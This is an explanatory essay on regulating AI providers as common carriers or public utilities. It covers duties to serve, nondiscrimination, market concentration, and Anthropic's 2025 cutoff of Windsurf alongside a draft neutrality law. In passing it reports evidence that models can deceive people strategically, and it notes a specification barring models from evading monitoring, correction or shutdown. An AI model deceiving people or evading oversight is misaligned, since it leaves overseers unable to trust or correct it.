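# Utility-Style Regulation of AI Models and Its Effects on How They Behave

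## Utility law and the ways a model's behavior is controlled

Utility-style regulation is a group of legal rules for businesses whose customers cannot easily go elsewhere or do without, such as railroads, telephone companies, electricity and water suppliers, and, in earlier centuries, ferries and inns. An ordinary shop may turn a customer away, charge a friend less, or close permanently without permission, but American federal law limits all three freedoms for telephone companies. The law professor Sitaraman (2026) observes in *AI as a Public Utility* that the idea of regulating AI this way has become increasingly common. One obvious candidate for such regulation is the provider, the company that runs a large AI model and sells access to it.

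A provider shapes which requests its model will fulfill, and it revises those limits fairly often. A duty to serve everyone, or to keep an old service running, would therefore affect the model's behavior as well as the provider's prices.

### Three regimes

American law has three regimes of this kind, and one company can fall under all of them. For example, a telephone company carries calls as a common carrier, often answers to a state utility commission, and belongs to the communications sector, which the federal government lists as critical infrastructure.

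A common carrier is a business that offers carriage or transmission to the public and must serve all comers on equal, reasonable terms. The idea goes back to medieval England, where in 1348 the King's Bench held a ferryman liable for a mare that died because he had overloaded his boat. *Off the Rails* (Ray, 2024) describes how courts then came to treat anyone who offered a trade to the public as having promised to do it with care, and how in 1694 an English court held a carrier liable for refusing goods. A customer whom a common carrier refuses can sue even if there is no regulator or statute.

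The Communications Act of 1934, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces, sets out the duties of companies that carry messages. The *Service and charges* section of the U.S. Code (2020) requires a carrier to furnish service "upon reasonable request". The carrier's charges and its "practices, classifications, and regulations" must be just and reasonable, but it may set different prices for different classes of message, such as day, night, press or government. Section 202 of the U.S. Code's telecommunications title outlaws "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" in "like communication service", and a carrier that knowingly breaks the rule forfeits $6,000 per offense plus $300 for each day it continues. Because of the words "unjust" and "like", a carrier may treat customers differently if it has a reason the law accepts or if the services really differ. Carriers also file their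 prices and terms with the FCC in public schedules called tariffs.

Under section 214 of the same U.S. Code title, a carrier also may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair service to a community" until the FCC certifies that this will not harm the public. The rule protects communities and parts of communities but does not mention individual subscribers. A carrier needs no certificate to change its plant, operation or equipment if the service remains adequate and its quality does not fall, and the FCC can authorize a temporary or emergency stoppage on request. If a carrier stops service without permission, the federal government, an affected state or "any party in interest" can ask a court for an injunction.

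A public utility provides an essential service, and a regulator supervises its prices, quality and customers' access. In the United States the regulator is usually a state commission. Cherry (2001), in *Crisis of Public Utility Deregulation And the Unrecognized Welfare State*, lists duties much like the carrier's: adequate service and facilities, just and reasonable rates, and service to all applicants without discrimination. American Affairs explains that regulators commonly set those rates by dividing the utility's costs by the units of service it sells. Cherry argues that utilities have further obligations in exchange for benefits from the state, such as the power to take land for their lines. They must serve a whole territory, expand as it grows (even at rates that do not cover the cost), and ask permission before they withdraw. These extra obligations began as terms in a contract with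 a local government, and legislatures later moved them into statutes.

Critical-infrastructure policy deals with failure and rarely with prices or access. A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), federal agencies sort operators into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates across them. The category has never had clear boundaries. By 2006 the government's national database had grown to 77,069 assets, including petting zoos and water parks.

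Most of the regime is voluntary and consists of shared intelligence, free security services and joint planning. Even this voluntary cooperation has shrunk since 2025, when the Trump administration ended the legal framework for confidential talks between agencies and companies. Binding powers cover only some areas. The Secretary of Energy can order grid operators to take specified measures during a declared grid emergency. A 2022 statute requires CISA to make certain companies report cyberattacks, but in February 2026 the government was still collecting comments on the proposed rule. Electricity also has mandatory reliability standards, which an industry body writes and a federal commission approves.

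AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) reports that the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called in August 2026 for the government to add it. Designation would mostly bring help, such as threat intelligence, incident response and higher priority for federal attention. It would not by itself oblige a provider to serve anyone. Existing sectors already use AI for core work. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid, and that it needs the grid's electricity, along with water and telecommunications, to run.

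| Duty | What the business must do | Main home in American law | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Supply anyone who makes a reasonable request and pays | Common carriage, utility law | Courts, the FCC, state commissions |
| Do not discriminate | Treat like customers alike in price and terms | Common carriage, utility law | Courts, the FCC, state commissions |
| Charge just and reasonable rates | Keep prices and practices within what the regulator accepts | Common carriage, utility law | The FCC, state commissions |
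| Give adequate service | Maintain enough facilities and capacity for the demand | Utility law, Communications Act | The FCC, state commissions |
| Do not stop without leave | Get approval before ending, reducing or impairing service | Utility law, Communications Act | The FCC, state commissions, courts by injunction |
| Meet reliability standards | Follow technical standards, obey emergency orders | Critical-infrastructure rules, chiefly for electricity | Federal energy regulators, the Secretary of Energy |

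### Who counts as a carrier or a utility

Lawyers have long argued about what puts a business under these duties. Under the oldest test, a business has them if it holds itself out to serve the public generally. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave the example of an innkeeper who hangs out a sign. The sign amounts to a promise to take in any traveler, and a traveler turned away without good reason can sue. A business that arranges terms with each customer in advance makes no such promise. In 1849 a Georgia court held that a health resort was not an inn, since its guests came for a season and could bargain beforehand. Courts also use the holding-out test under the Communications Act, because the Act circularly defines a common carrier as, roughly, anyone engaged as a common carrier for hire. Awkwardly, a business may be able to escape these duties by becoming choosier about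 its customers.

In a different line of cases, courts ask whether a business is "affected with a public interest". In *Munn v. Illinois*, an 1870s case about grain elevators, the Supreme Court stretched that phrase to cover all property devoted "to a use in which the public has an interest", which is broad enough to include a bakery. By 1923 the Court had settled on narrower categories, which were holders of public privileges, such as railroads and utilities; a few occupations carried over from early law, such as inns, cabs and gristmills; and businesses that had grown into a public role. Cherry finds that in all of them the service is important, customers cannot get it in a competitive market, and the effects spread through the community. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the Court declared that there is no closed class of such businesses and that a state may regulate any trade in the public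 interest. Most commentators concluded that the decision had ended the old category, but Cherry thinks they misread it.

The middle item on Cherry's list, lack of competition, has become a separate test called market power. Whether history supports this test depends partly on how one reads the law of inns. Cherry says an innkeeper had a "virtual monopoly" over a traveler who arrived after dark. Ray replies that there is no evidence that courts ever distinguished between inns with local competitors and inns without them, and cites a judge's remark from 1701 that the presence of several inns on the road did not excuse any of them. This is a fair objection to market power as the rule itself, but Cherry could still be right that it explains why people wanted the rule.

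Ray would drop the market-power test and return to what he calls twin tracks. The first covers businesses that hold themselves out as serving the public and carry people or physical goods, with a matching rule for inns. Courts imposed duties on them because travelers and shippers are easy to strand or rob. The second covers businesses that owe service in return for using a privilege only the state can grant, such as eminent domain, a public right-of-way, a legal monopoly or public money. Railroads fit both descriptions, which is how people came to confuse the two. Telegraph companies took land for their lines but carried no goods, and the Supreme Court eventually declined to treat them like carriers of parcels. Ray concludes that social media platforms meet neither test.

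Sitaraman doubts that any such formula ever determined which businesses were regulated. He says the test was "never mechanical" and worked by analogy, like recognizing a family resemblance. Regulated businesses tended to provide inputs to many other activities and to sell services, which buyers cannot resell as they can goods. Something also usually limited competition: a market that one or a few firms could serve most cheaply, a network that gained value with each new user, high switching costs, or a need for rival firms to interconnect. He lists banks, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths among the industries that lawmakers once governed on these principles.

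Since *Nebbia*, a legislature has not had to win this argument before imposing utility duties on a new industry. The tests matter more when a refused customer sues without a statute to rely on, or when a company claims that a statute violates its constitutional rights.

### How a provider controls a deployed model

In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali divides the AI industry into four layers, chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and compares them to coal, railroads, power plants and factories. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the market for cloud computing, which is rented computing power. At the model layer, the provider has most of the control over how a model behaves. Application developers add their own rules, and their software sends requests to the model through an interface called an API.

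Providers begin controlling a model's behavior in training. A behavioral specification is a provider's written statement of how its model should act, including what it should refuse. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version the Model Spec and announced the current edition on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. To turn such a document into behavior, a provider typically has the model produce many answers, has people or other models grade them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make well-graded answers more likely. The resulting behavior is a tendency, so a slightly reworded request can get a different result. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026),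 likewise describes the document as what the company aspires to. Unlike a tariff, which binds both carrier and customer, a specification has no binding force on its own.

The Model Spec also ranks instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within what developers allow. The spec has relatively few hard rules and many defaults, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. A request for help making a bomb falls under a hard rule that neither developer nor user can lift. A request for a roast, meaning comic insults, conflicts only with a default against abuse, so the user's wish should generally prevail.

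Training alone cannot fully control a model's behavior, and an earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes itself as only one component of the company's safety strategy. The other components are easiest to see by following a single request. Suppose an engineer at a water company uses a maintenance assistant that a software firm has built on a provider's API. The engineer asks for a script to check whether the company's pump controllers have a known security flaw. A good answer would help an attacker about as much as a defender. Providers handle the next steps differently, but a typical sequence looks like this.

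The provider's servers first check the software firm's account. If the provider has banned the firm for breaking its usage policies, the servers reject the request from the engineer, who may never have heard of the provider, along with requests from all the firm's other customers.

The next control is a safety classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. It scores each request, and the provider sets the threshold for flagging. A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also more engineers with legitimate requests. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, 100 of a million requests are malicious, and the classifier catches 95 of them but wrongly flags one in 200 harmless requests. It therefore stops about 5,000 harmless requests, which make up roughly 98% of all the requests it stops. Some providers loosen the filter for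 customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

The provider can send a flagged request to a weaker model, less skilled in the dangerous subject, instead of blocking it. The engineer then gets an answer, but it may be worse, and the engineer will not know why unless the provider discloses the switch.

If the request reaches the main model, it arrives with the software firm's standing instructions, which the engineer usually cannot see. These might describe the product as a tool for licensed utility staff, or they might restrict it to maintenance schedules. The model's training shapes how it responds to the request and instructions together. It may write the script, write a harmless part of it, or refuse. A refusal can come from the model or from a filter, and the engineer may not be able to tell which. A second classifier may also screen the answer as the model produces it and cut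 it off partway through.

The provider may keep a record afterwards. OpenAI's overview of its policies, reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, mentions testing and monitoring alongside the usage policies. Repeated similar requests could lead to a warning, suspension or ban.

By the time the engineer sends the same words again six months later, the provider may have made a safety update, a change to the model or its filters to reduce harmful behavior. Some providers let developers pin a fixed version of a model, but the filters around it can still change. Eventually the provider retires the model, and requests to it either fail or go to a successor that behaves differently. (Cornelißen notes that the October 2026 Model Spec prohibits the model from evading monitoring, correction or shutdown.) Open-weight models are an exception to most of this, because anyone who downloads the parameters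 can remove the filters and keep running the model for as long as they like.

### Which duty touches which control

The duty to serve would affect account bans, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals, because each leaves someone without what they asked for. A ban looks most like the old case of a carrier turning a customer away. A dispute over the engineer's script would be about what counts as a "reasonable request" under the statute, and whether the provider, a regulator or a court decides that.

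The rule against discrimination would apply to any difference in how the provider treats customers, such as looser filters for those it has vetted, special permissions in a developer's instructions, or a weaker model for some accounts. A hospital and a hobbyist can therefore enter the same prompt and get different answers. A regulator would have to decide whether the two were buying a "like" service and, if so, whether the provider had a good reason for treating them differently.

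A requirement that rates be just and reasonable would cover the price of access and the charge when a weaker model answers in place of the one the customer selected. The Communications Act also applies this standard to a carrier's practices and regulations. An AI law with the same wording could bring usage policies under review, and possibly the behavioral specification too.

Fallback also matters to the duty of adequate service because it affects quality, as do usage limits and any update that makes the model worse at something customers relied on. The FCC can order a carrier to equip itself with adequate facilities, and a carrier that ignores the order forfeits $1,200 a day.

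The rule against stopping service without permission applies most directly to retiring a model. Its application to safety updates is less clear. An update that removes an ability might "reduce, or impair" service and need a certificate, or it might count as one of the changes in operation or equipment that don't need one. A ban on a single account would probably fall outside the rule, since section 214 concerns service to communities.

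Reliability standards would govern how a provider tests an update, when it releases one, and what takes over if the main model goes down. Emergency powers like the Secretary of Energy's, by contrast, let an official tell the operator what to do with the system while the emergency lasts.

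## The proposal to regulate AI as a public utility

Law professors, economists, socialists and at least one Senate candidate have called for treating AI as a public utility, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some worry that a few companies will overcharge the firms that build on their models, or drive them out of business. Others worry that a model might help someone cause harm, for example by making a weapon. A rule that solves one of these problems may do nothing about the other, and some would make it worse.

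### What the supporters want

The most detailed plan is Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They examine each layer of the AI industry and find the heaviest concentration near the bottom, where Nvidia had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI graphics chips. Their preferred tool is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying goods (with one exception) for companies in which they held a stake, so that they had no freight of their own to favor. A similar rule for AI would keep cloud companies out of the model and application businesses, and Google, which is in all three, would have to split. Regulators would find the rule easy to enforce because they would only need to check whether a company is in a forbidden business.

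As a fallback, they would let a company stay in several layers but require it to treat all customers alike, including its own subsidiaries. They would consider this rule for chips, cloud computing and training data, and also for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and the APIs that give access to them. They also suggest that the government run its own computing service to compete with private ones.

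Sitaraman has since set out the goals of public utility regulation. Many are to protect one business from another or to help an industry build a reliable national system, and have little to do with household bills. He says there was never a single blueprint for these rules, so lawmakers have to decide which layers of AI to regulate and which tools suit each. On this view, someone can support regulating AI as a utility without wanting a commission to set the price of ChatGPT.

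In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the economists Vipra and Korinek (2023) focus more on the models themselves, though only the most capable ones. They think governments may need to require reasonable prices, equal access, and minimum standards of safety, privacy and reliability if these models become important enough to the economy. A company might even need a license to operate. They are wary of price caps because a regulator would struggle to learn a provider's costs, which change quickly.

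Huber and Buck open their Jacobin essay, *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and with evidence that models can deceive people strategically. They also want a public jobs program for workers displaced by AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who was running in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, told Bridge Michigan in mid-2026 that no other industry could "cause human demise" to the same degree. He wanted public ownership as well as regulation, and liked Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a one-time 50% tax that AI companies would pay in stock. But he added that public shareholding would not help if nobody enforced the safety requirements and a catastrophe followed.

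Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the word "utility" differently. In a remark that Sitaraman quotes, he foresees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". He is predicting that people will use AI all the time and take it for granted. The remark does not cover what the seller would owe them, such as regulated rates or continued service.

### Does the market tend toward one company?

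An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than two or more firms could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street would cost about as much as the first and reach nobody new. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for leading AI models also tends toward natural monopoly. A company must spend heavily on training before it has any customers. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, reportedly cost over $100 million to train. Each further answer costs little, so the company with the most customers can recover its training costs with the smallest charge per customer.

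How much this matters depends on the size of the market, as some invented numbers show. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs a tenth of a cent. If customers send a trillion requests, one company can serve them for $2 billion, while two companies that each train a model need $3 billion, or 50% more. If customers send ten trillion requests, the totals are $11 billion and $12 billion, so the second company adds only about 9%, which might be a reasonable price for having a choice. Vipra and Korinek accept that the market may be large enough for more than one firm. But monopoly becomes more likely if training costs grow as fast as demand, and they cite an estimate that the computing needed to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months.

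Serving customers may also cost more than the argument assumes. Narechania and Sitaraman repeat a 2023 estimate that Microsoft might need more than 20,000 servers, at $200,000 each, to run ChatGPT for every user of its Bing search engine. That $4 billion is roughly forty times the reported cost of training GPT-4, though such training estimates usually leave out the trial runs. A company with twice as many users would need roughly twice as many servers. The figures are old, but costs that rise with use don't favor the largest firm the way training costs do.

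Network effects, in which each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, are weaker still. Vipra and Korinek find only minor ones for models. Conversations with users can become training data, and people write more guides for the most popular model. These effects could grow if a provider turns its model into a platform with an app store, or builds it into a search engine or email service that already has a billion users.

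The argument based on switching costs seems stronger. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so switching takes work even when redirecting software from one API to another is easy, as it often is. The common API that Narechania and Sitaraman propose would make redirecting easier, but the software firm behind the water company's maintenance assistant would still have to rewrite its instructions for a new model, find out again which requests the model refuses, and repeat any fine-tuning (extra training on the firm's own data). For that firm, the provider may be what Sitaraman calls a functional monopoly, even in a market with several good models.

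The market has so far produced an oligopoly. OpenAI was the clear leader in mid-2023, when Vipra and Korinek compared visits to chatbots. By 2025, according to the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic took 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has some interest in those figures, and API spending isn't directly comparable with chatbot visits. Still, the three companies together took 88% of the spending. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each firm's percentage share, which here gives at least 2,770. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

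Critics can fairly answer that a snapshot of the market doesn't show how often the leader changes. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to succeed with it commercially. A company that could lose its customers within a year has a strong reason to keep prices down and quality up. If a regulator took three years to decide a fair price for a model, few people might still be using it by then.

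Supporters reasonably reply that a series of short monopolies can still ruin the firms that depend on them. If a supplier cuts a company off this week, as Anthropic did to the coding startup Windsurf in 2025, the prospect of a new market leader next year does little to help. Favoritism can matter over short periods too. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, and Vipra and Korinek think regulators should watch such arrangements because they can put the recipients ahead of their competitors. This is a good argument for rules on notice and equal treatment, but a weaker one for price controls, since a new rival can push prices down without a regulator.

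The law does not strictly require a monopoly either, a point Ray argued from the history of inns. *Common Carriage's Domain* (Yoo, 2018) gives later examples, including taxis, trucks, and railroads that shared a long-distance route, although Yoo is skeptical of extending common carriage to new industries.

### Would open-weight models be enough?

Competition from open-weight models ought to limit what the leading companies can charge. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models somewhat behind the best, many of them open. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?*, a 2026 post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, similarly argues that the second- or third-best model will be more than enough for the average person.

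Narechania and Sitaraman are unconvinced. They say that openness comes in degrees, and that some licenses forbid using a model to compete with its maker. Anyone running an open model still needs chips and, usually, a cloud company, which may sell a competing model. They give the example of MongoDB, an open-source database on which Amazon built a competing service in 2019. Large companies can also release software for free to strengthen their position, as Google did with its Android phone system.

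These are good reasons to doubt that open models will end concentration in chips and cloud computing. They are weaker reasons to doubt that open models can protect firms from sudden cutoffs or changes in a model's behavior. A firm with its own copy of a model can move it to another cloud company, and nobody can change what the model refuses without the firm's agreement. However, the firm may have to settle for a weaker model and do its own safety work.

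### The telephone comparison

The duties in the Communications Act developed around telephone service, so the differences between the telephone and AI industries matter. After Alexander Graham Bell's basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies opened. Their lines often didn't connect with the Bell company's, and in some towns a shop needed two telephones to reach all its customers. Governments eventually accepted a regulated near-monopoly. Much later they brought back competition in local service, partly by requiring telephone companies to connect with each other and to let customers keep their numbers when they switched, as Narechania and Sitaraman describe.

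AI has no real equivalent of the two telephones, because a person who uses one model loses nothing when a friend uses another. The common API is more like letting telephone customers keep their numbers when they switch companies, but the comparison is imperfect. Those customers get the same calls as before, whereas a developer who switches gets a model that behaves differently. Vipra and Korinek also suggest that governments could break up AI companies, as the US government did with AT&T, if milder measures fail.

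Yoo's explanation of why common carriage worked in some industries and disappointed in others is probably the best argument against applying it to models. He finds that it works best under five conditions:

- the product is a commodity;
- it connects to other products in simple ways;
- the technology is uniform and stable;
- the network is fully built;
- demand for each firm's product is fairly steady.

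Yoo thought broadband was a poor fit for utility regulation, and AI models seem to meet most of his conditions even less well. The technology changes with every release, and customers switch providers. The network is also far from complete. Bridge Michigan reports that a single new data center complex in Michigan will cost $56 billion. Only the second condition looks promising, since an API call is mostly text in and text out.

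The commodity condition is the hardest to apply to AI models. Units of a commodity are interchangeable, as kilowatt-hours are, so a regulator can tell whether two customers got the same thing. But a model can respond differently to the same words, and customers rarely ask for the same thing. If the water company's engineer gets a worse script than an engineer at a hospital, the provider may have discriminated, the two software firms may have given the model different instructions, or the difference may be due to chance. A regulator could easily compare what the two paid per word, but that would not show whether one of them got worse service.

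The Communications Act makes much the same distinction. It defines telecommunications as sending a user's chosen information "without change in the form or content". Services that generate, transform or process information belong to a separate category, and the FCC has long held that no service can belong to both. A model has to transform what users send it to be useful, so anyone who wants carrier duties for models probably needs a new statute.

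Raw computing power fits the old categories better. A customer rents a specific type of chip for a set time and can measure its speed. Narechania and Sitaraman call computing power a "commodity product" that should be open to all uses, like electricity. They note, however, that cloud companies have been adding specialized hardware and software that make it less interchangeable. Ownership is also highly concentrated. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, cites a report that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. She adds that in 2024 the Commerce Department found that access to computing power was a significant chokepoint even for people working with open-weight models.

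Some historical evidence supports starting at this layer. In an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Chen & Kshirsagar on Who Will Benefit from GenAI Infrastructure* (2026), Felix Chen and Kshirsagar conclude that societies gained from earlier infrastructure booms when the assets outlasted the companies that built them and when regulation kept the owners from taking the profits of everyone downstream.

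But rules for cloud companies would have little effect on how models behave. A cloud company with a duty to serve would have to rent chips to any model developer who could pay, but the developer would still decide what its model refuses.

### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies come to steer the agency that oversees them. Vipra and Korinek take this risk seriously even though they favor regulation. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens small companies more, and a large company may lobby for requirements that its rivals can't afford.

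In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Cohen gives the example of established companies that have been among the loudest opponents of cleaner electricity and water conservation because existing regulations protect their position. In the Michigan race, a spokesperson for El-Sayed's opponent Mallory McMorrow made a milder version of the complaint, calling the state's utility regulation "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive". Yoo lists weak incentives to cut costs, less innovation, and easier collusion between firms among the failings of common carriage.

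Sitaraman answers that regulation that helps a business isn't necessarily corrupt, because building up an industry was often part of the purpose. That is true, but it doesn't address Cohen's point about companies that later use the rules to resist change. The danger probably depends on the regulatory tool. A ban on owning both a cloud company and a model developer leaves little to negotiate each year. A commission that reviewed prices or usage policies would deal constantly with the same few companies and depend on them for most of its information.

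### Is access essential yet?

A duty to serve makes the most sense for things people can't do without. In *Access to Generative AI*, Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026) propose that access to a technology turns from a privilege into a right once people who lack it can no longer take a meaningful part in society. They note that many of today's necessities began as luxuries for the rich.

Several people want governments to act before AI clearly passes that test. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, OpenAI's head of policy, Lehane (2025), argues for treating access to AI as a right now, since earlier technologies such as railroads and electricity left deep inequalities. This position suits a company that sells access, though less so if the right would stop it from turning customers away. Frazier's *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026) calls on Congress to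 guarantee people a supply of AI, and notes that rural Americans waited decades for electricity. *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, by the former FCC chairman Wheeler, warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access.

Wide use of AI doesn't prove that people need it. Cohen cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of American adults said they used generative AI, but necessity depends on what happens to those who don't. They can still open a bank account, see a doctor or apply for a job, even if they do some things more slowly. Vipra and Korinek think exclusion could become a great economic disadvantage as models spread through the economy. That seems likely enough, but it hasn't clearly happened to most people yet.

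The argument from necessity also depends on how good a model people need. If a second-best model is good enough for most purposes, the argument supports guaranteed access to some decent model, perhaps a public one, but not to Anthropic's or OpenAI's best. The exception would be work in which people compete directly, where a slightly better model may determine who wins. A business that has built its product around one model needs that model regardless of what the general public needs, because switching is expensive.

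### Market power and dangerous behavior

Narechania and Sitaraman say that their subject is concentration and that they don't try to solve every problem with AI, but they think competition can improve behavior. They imagine a company that has little reason to make its cancer-diagnosis software more accurate because the software has no real rival. More competitors, or rules about quality, would help the patients.

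Competition helps less when the customer wants something dangerous. A buyer who wants help with a weapon would prefer the provider with the weakest filters. Vipra and Korinek worry that competing companies will release models too fast and spend too little on safety research. They suggest that a dominant company might be more careful because it would bear more of the cost of an accident. But if a whole industry relies on one model, a single error could halt the industry. Breaking up the leading providers could therefore reduce the risk of an industry-wide failure while increasing the risk that companies neglect safety.

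Equal access conflicts with safety more directly. Narechania and Sitaraman mention that lawmakers could require users to have licenses, or could make cloud and model companies liable for harmful uses, which would push the companies to screen customers. They concede that such measures might raise barriers to new firms. Screening also means turning some people away, which a duty to serve is meant to prevent. A law could combine screening with a duty to serve only if it defined which refusals were reasonable.

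The public utility label fits Huber, Buck and El-Sayed's fears rather badly, because the classic utility duties push a company to supply more people on better terms. Cohen points out that limits on power plant pollution come from environmental statutes such as the Clean Air Act, not from utility law. Cohen argues that utility law deals much more with who gets access than with how companies design a system or what goes into it. Cohen traces models' invented facts and antisocial answers largely to their training data. An agency with only the traditional powers over access and pricing could ensure that everyone got a model at a fair price, but the model could still have these flaws.

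Public ownership would not necessarily fill the gap. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog post expresses doubt that it would bring democratic control, since a few government experts might end up making complicated decisions out of public view. El-Sayed's other suggestion, oversight like that of federal banking regulators, fits the danger better. Vipra and Korinek also draw on banking, suggesting that regulators could make leading AI companies invest in safety research in proportion to the risks, much as they make large banks hold capital against possible losses.

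## Anthropic's cutoff of Windsurf and a draft neutrality law

In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan, researchers at Vanderbilt and Yale, published *AI Neutrality*, which includes a draft law that would limit when an AI provider can turn customers away. Their main example is Windsurf, which lost most of its access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025.

### How Windsurf lost Claude

Windsurf sells an AI coding assistant. Its users can choose among models from many companies, and in spring 2025 Windsurf recommended Anthropic's. By April it had annualized revenue of $100 million, and the press was reporting that OpenAI wanted to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May the press reported a deal, but OpenAI never formally confirmed one.

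Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose nearly all its direct supply of the Claude 3 models. Windsurf, which Cognition later bought, complained in *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (Cognition, 2025) that it had been "continuously willing to pay for the capacity". It took the models away from free and trial users, looked for capacity from other companies that run Claude, and cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Users could still reach Claude, including the new Claude Sonnet 4, by giving Windsurf a key from their own Anthropic accounts, but some left for competitors.

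An Anthropic spokesperson explained that the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, then told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), Kaplan also mentioned limited computing power, which Anthropic was expanding with Amazon's help. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Anthropic may also have been motivated by having its own coding assistant to sell, Claude Code.

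Later events help distinguish these motives. OpenAI's bid collapsed, and on July 11 Google confirmed that it had hired Windsurf's chief executive and other senior staff in a $2.4 billion deal. Days later, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin* quotes Jeff Wang, a leader at one of the two companies, as saying "we're friends with Anthropic again". By July 16 all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

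Anthropic resumed supplying Windsurf within about a week of OpenAI's departure, so OpenAI's bid was probably the main reason for the cutoff. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect Claude Code, it would have had little reason to resume, because Windsurf was still a competitor. Anthropic's capacity may have grown over the same six weeks, but it would be quite a coincidence if that had allowed it to resume just after OpenAI left.

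*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls Anthropic's power over Windsurf a "kill switch". The term seems a little strong, since Windsurf kept hundreds of thousands of daily users and, by Wang's account, was doubling its business revenue every quarter. But a startup with less money or fewer alternative models might not have lasted six weeks.

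### What the draft would ban

The draft's main clause closely follows section 202, the telephone discrimination rule. It bans "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among "similarly situated customers", along with any "undue or unreasonable preference". It covers charges and a list of practices that includes access, speed, rate limits, reliability and "version availability", meaning which models a customer can use. This would probably catch a provider that quietly gave suspected rivals worse service, an issue that Claude Fable 5 raised in 2026. The list doesn't mention a model's refusal to answer a particular question, but it is open-ended, so a court could add refusals. A court could also treat a usage policy as one of the "regulations" that the clause covers.

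The draft omits two of the telephone duties: to furnish service on reasonable request and to keep prices just and reasonable. A provider could charge everyone a very high price, or refuse a category of requests from everyone, without breaking the main clause. But it could not supply one company and refuse another just like it, which comes close to a duty to serve any applicant that resembles its existing customers.

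Ramzanali and Rajan also want to protect potential customers, but the ban on discrimination mentions only "customers". A company that the provider has never served, or has just banned, may not count as one. Such a company would have a stronger claim under the ban on undue preferences, which covers "any particular person or class of persons".

The draft does not define "similarly situated", although almost every dispute would depend on the term's meaning. Two companies can buy the same things but differ in who owns them, what they plan to do with the model, or how likely they are to misuse it. The draft's only guidance is that the rule applies to all customers, including companies that the provider owns, has invested in or has partnered with. OpenAI's startup fund, for instance, has invested in the legal software company Harvey, which uses OpenAI's models. Ramzanali and Rajan note that no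 law now stops OpenAI from favoring Harvey over other legal startups, and under their draft it would have to treat them alike. The draft's list of affiliations does not include customers owned by a rival, as Windsurf was about to be.

The draft law also might not cover a provider's own products. It is meant to cover a provider's "own uses", but Claude Code is a product, not a company that buys from Anthropic, so a court might not consider it a customer. Congress could easily fix this by naming in-house products in the text.

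The draft also has five narrower bans. A provider may not:

- bundle a model with a product that the model does not need;
- favor affiliated companies when computing power or another resource is scarce;
- charge customers for switching to another model or for using several;
- use nonpublic business information from a customer's application to compete with it;
- make access conditional on any of these practices.

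These bans lack the words "unjust" and "unreasonable", so a provider could not defend itself by giving a good reason for its conduct. That makes the ban on bundles look too broad. A subscription that combined a chatbot with file storage might break it, even if customers could buy the two separately.

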